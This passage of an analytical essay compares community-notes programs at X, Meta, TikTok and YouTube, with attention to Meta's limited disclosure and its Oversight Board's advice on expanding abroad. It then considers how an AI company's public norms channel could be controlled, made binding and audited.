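|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2021 | March 2025 | July 2025 | 2024, as a pilot |
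| Countries | Worldwide | United States, with tests in 16 others | United States | United States |
| Who may contribute | People with a six-month-old account, a verified phone and no recent violations | Adults with a six-month-old account in good standing and a verified phone or two-factor login | Adults with a six-month-old account and no recent violations | People with an active channel in good standing |
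| Public code | Yes | No | No | None known |
| Public data | Notes, ratings and enrollment | Recently published notes | No ratings or note data | None known |
| Effect on the post | People share it less, and the author can't earn money from it | No limit on reach and no penalty | Unclear | Unclear |

In all four, the company alone can move the threshold, change who takes part, rewrite the algorithm or close the program.

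Public information about TikTok and YouTube is older and less detailed, so their columns describe the programs around launch. TikTok announced its version, Footnotes, in April 2025 and launched it in July, when nearly 80,000 people had qualified to contribute (TikTok, 2025). The Express Tribune reports that TikTok chose to use its own algorithm. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, TikTok had not made that algorithm or its note data public by late 2025.

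YouTube at first chose the raters too, and a company that chooses the raters also determines which disagreements its software can bridge. YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* explains that outside evaluators, who already judged its search results and recommendations, would rate the first notes. According to 9to5Google, participants could later review one another's notes.

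Control can also change hands. A joint venture is now responsible for content moderation on TikTok in the United States, according to Silver Lake, one of its investors. Footnotes contributors had no vote on that, and neither did Birdwatch volunteers when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Musk embraced Birdwatch, which Poynter (2025) calls a surprise, but another buyer could have closed it.

### How much Meta discloses

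In late 2025, de la Fuente and colleagues found that Meta had released neither its Community Notes algorithm nor its contributors' ratings. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, wrote in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) that Meta planned to publish data on par with X's.

Meta's Community Notes page, updated on September 9, 2026, links to published notes but offers no code, ratings or rejected notes. Meta says there that it is still working out how best to share information about the program, so the Board was describing a plan that Meta had not yet carried out.

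X's public code can't supply the details that Meta hasn't published about its own system. In a request to the Board, Meta (2025) wrote that it "initially" built the system on X's algorithm, then described a score that combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus. It did not give the threshold.

This secrecy made Meta's notes hard to study during the November 2026 midterms. Meta's public dashboard links to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis found that the dashboard also exposed a data feed that seemed to contain all of that day's published notes, and he used the feed to collect 6,519 notes between October 4 and November 3. That is about 210 a day, reasonably close to the average of 240 that a Meta spokesperson gave.

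Mantzarlis had an AI model pick out the notes about US politics, checked 5% of its decisions by hand and agreed with 90% of those. About a quarter of all notes were political, with a higher share on Facebook and Threads than on Instagram. Contributors could also correct politicians' posts, which Meta used to forbid its fact-checkers from flagging.

Meta doesn't release the notes that failed, so outsiders can't measure success rates there as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did on X. The review also relied on a feed that Meta could close at any time.

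Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* (2026) cites its earlier analysis of posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Corrective notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. Meta replied that its program is newer than X's and labels twice as many posts a day as its US fact-checking program did. Indicator's figures and Meta's labeling claim can both be true if Meta's contributors mostly write about things fact-checkers don't cover. Openness doesn't guarantee good coverage either, since NewsGuard found that most of the false midterm posts it tracked on X had no note.

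Meta's totals are hard to interpret because it isn't always clear whether they count proposed or published notes. In September 2026, Meta announced 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. A year earlier, it had reported 15,000 proposed notes, of which about 6% were published, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. If the 50,000 were also proposals, the same publication rate would give about 3,000 published notes in a year and a half. Mantzarlis collected more than twice that many in a month, so Meta was probably counting published notes this time.

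Stephan Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, thinks the total is small either way. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares it with the 49.3 million posts that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, because software copies each fact-checker's label to matching posts. According to Meta's September page, raters can approve adding an existing note to nearly identical posts on the same app, although Mündges writes that every copy of a post needs its own note.

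### What Meta let its Oversight Board examine

In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which factors should lead it to exclude a country when expanding Community Notes outside the United States. It asked the Board not to examine the product's general design or how its algorithm worked. Meta shared a few figures in confidence, such as the average time to consensus, but not the detailed data. The Board's opinion of March 26, 2026 therefore relied mostly on research about X and did not judge how well Meta's program worked in the United States.

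The Board discussed the algorithm anyway, because it creates some of the risks abroad. Suppose a country's worst violence is directed at a small ethnic minority, but raters there mostly disagree about two political parties. The algorithm will favor notes that both parties' supporters rate well, so a note that slanders the minority could pass if both sides dislike that minority. The Board also warned that governments might identify and punish contributors, organized networks might manipulate the ratings, and notes might come too late in a crisis.

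It listed conditions and did not name individual countries:

| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave it out until Meta shows that it can protect contributors |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave it out at first, until tests show that the safeguards work |
| Crisis or long conflict | Don't introduce notes |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave it out |
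| Major election with serious risks | Don't launch before or during the election if safeguards are too weak |
| Languages the system can't handle | Delay the launch |
| Divisions that don't fit a single axis | Use extreme caution and test in more familiar settings first |

Meta had promised to respond publicly within 60 days. Its response, on a page titled *Community Notes PAO*, is dated June 5, 71 days after the opinion, though Meta may have posted part of it earlier. The Board recommended that Meta report every six months on its criteria for choosing countries, with evidence of how it applied them. Meta marked this recommendation "implementing in part." It promised updates on any criteria it considered, but did not commit to the six-month schedule or to evidence for each country.

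Three months later, Meta opened sign-ups in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Oversight Board (2026) replied on September 10 that its risk factors "certainly exist" in some of these countries and that it had not received the first report. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* quotes a stronger objection from the International Fact-Checking Network, which accused Meta of testing in places the Board had warned about. The network cited political detentions in Nicaragua, disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and instability in Venezuela. Meta did not address the criticism directly.

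The accusation is partly premature. Meta publishes no notes in these countries during the test, professional fact-checking continues, and the Board had recommended testing. But even a test creates records of who volunteered to write and rate notes, which a repressive government might want. Mündges also objects that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

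### Whether openness restrains an owner

Keith Coleman's main defense of Community Notes is that X has no button for changing one note's status. This restrains Musk because, to remove a note that follows X's content rules, X would have to change a rule that also affects other notes, and outsiders could compare the new code with the old.

Meta similarly promises that the community, not the company, decides which notes to write and how to rate them. Outsiders can't verify this. Meta also has some influence over which posts contributors see. When people request a note on a post that Meta's software predicts will break its content rules, the software makes that post less visible to contributors while it awaits review. The Board pointed out that these may be the posts that most need a note.

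Critics answer that an owner who controls the general rules can block a particular result without an override button. Suppose an AI company runs a norms channel with a threshold of 0.40, and one proposal would make its chatbot tell users when a rival's product suits them better. The proposal has 75% support on both sides, which gives it an intercept of about 0.43 in the simplified model of Community Notes. The company's two favorite proposals have 85% support and score 0.52. If the company raises the threshold to 0.50, its favorites still pass and the proposal about rivals fails. The company can do this with public code and without changing any votes, and it can say that it wants broader agreement.

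Openness would expose this change but wouldn't prevent it. It would be better to fix the threshold before voting begins and apply any change only to later proposals, so that the company couldn't choose a threshold after seeing the scores.

Community Notes' public code lets outsiders see what X changed but not why, which makes it hard to judge an owner's motives. In February 2025, during a dispute over notes that cited a poll on President Volodymyr Zelensky's popularity in Ukraine, Musk wrote on X that governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming Community Notes, and promised a fix. Over the next three months, X lengthened the maximum wait before a note could appear and began looking for coordination between writers and raters. These changes affected notes on every subject, and X had good reasons to make them whatever Musk thought of the poll, so the timing alone doesn't show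 that his complaint caused them.

An owner's power to change the rules can also help contributors and users. In 2025, users of Meta's platforms could not appeal notes on their posts. By September 2026, Meta let them ask for a review by different contributors, who can take the note down if they agree that it isn't helpful.

### What an AI company would control

A laboratory with its own norms channel would have all these powers and would also choose the questions. It could copy the limits Meta set for the Oversight Board. For example, it could ask the public which countries should get a romantic AI companion, but not whether the companion should discourage users from leaving. People could then vote freely but have no say over the part of the product that worries them most.

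The company would also decide whether to comply, and the public would find compliance harder to check than on X, where anyone can open a post and see whether a Helpful note is there. An AI company could add a norm to its published rules but train the model on it badly, or let another instruction override it. A user who gets one bad answer can't tell whether the model usually follows the norm.

### What could bind the company

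An outside host could run the software, store the votes and publish the results even when the company disliked them. None of the four platforms has such a host. Outside organizations have helped AI labs run fixed rounds of consultation, as the Collective Intelligence Project did with Anthropic in 2023, but no major lab is publicly known to have given an outside organization control of a permanent channel for public input.

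The host would also need secure funding. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* (2026) mentions reports that Meta has considered ending its funding of the Board by 2028. A host might hesitate to publish an unwelcome result if the AI company could stop paying it in response. The company could reduce this pressure by paying for five years in advance.

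X already publishes its code and data. If the mechanism is used for norms, the host should also release failed proposals and archive every version of the code. But votes on abortion or religion can reveal a great deal about a person, even under a random account number. The Board's warning about retaliation applies too, so in some countries the host might have to give detailed ratings only to approved researchers.

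A duty to answer exists in a weak form. Meta promises to respond to its Oversight Board within 60 days, and Vorarlberg's guidelines require a response to each citizens' council. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that for 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations, Meta has committed either to carry them out or to explore whether it can. Meta has no formal obligation to follow the Board's policy advice.

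An AI company should have to answer more clearly, stating whether it accepts a norm, why, the exact wording it will adopt and the date when a model will follow it. It could also agree that a norm takes effect unless it publishes a refusal by the deadline, so it could no longer keep its existing rule by delaying.

The companies face or have promised two kinds of independent audit, but neither is designed to test whether a bridging algorithm treats opposed groups fairly. The European Union's disinformation code has been part of its Digital Services Act since July 2025, and auditors check each year whether companies keep the commitments they made under the code. But companies can make fewer commitments, and Jahangir reports that the number of measures they signed up to has fallen by about 31% since 2022. Meta has said it may review its own commitments on fact-checking. The TikTok joint venture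 has promised outside audits of its data security.

An auditor of a norms channel would need access to the votes and the model. The auditor could rerun the scoring and test the model with several hundred questions before and after the company adopts a norm, without telling the company which questions it will use. If the norm were that a chatbot should mention a better rival product, the auditor could ask for shopping advice where independent reviewers preferred the rival. If the model still recommended its maker's product nearly every time after the norm was adopted, that would show the company had not put the norm into practice.
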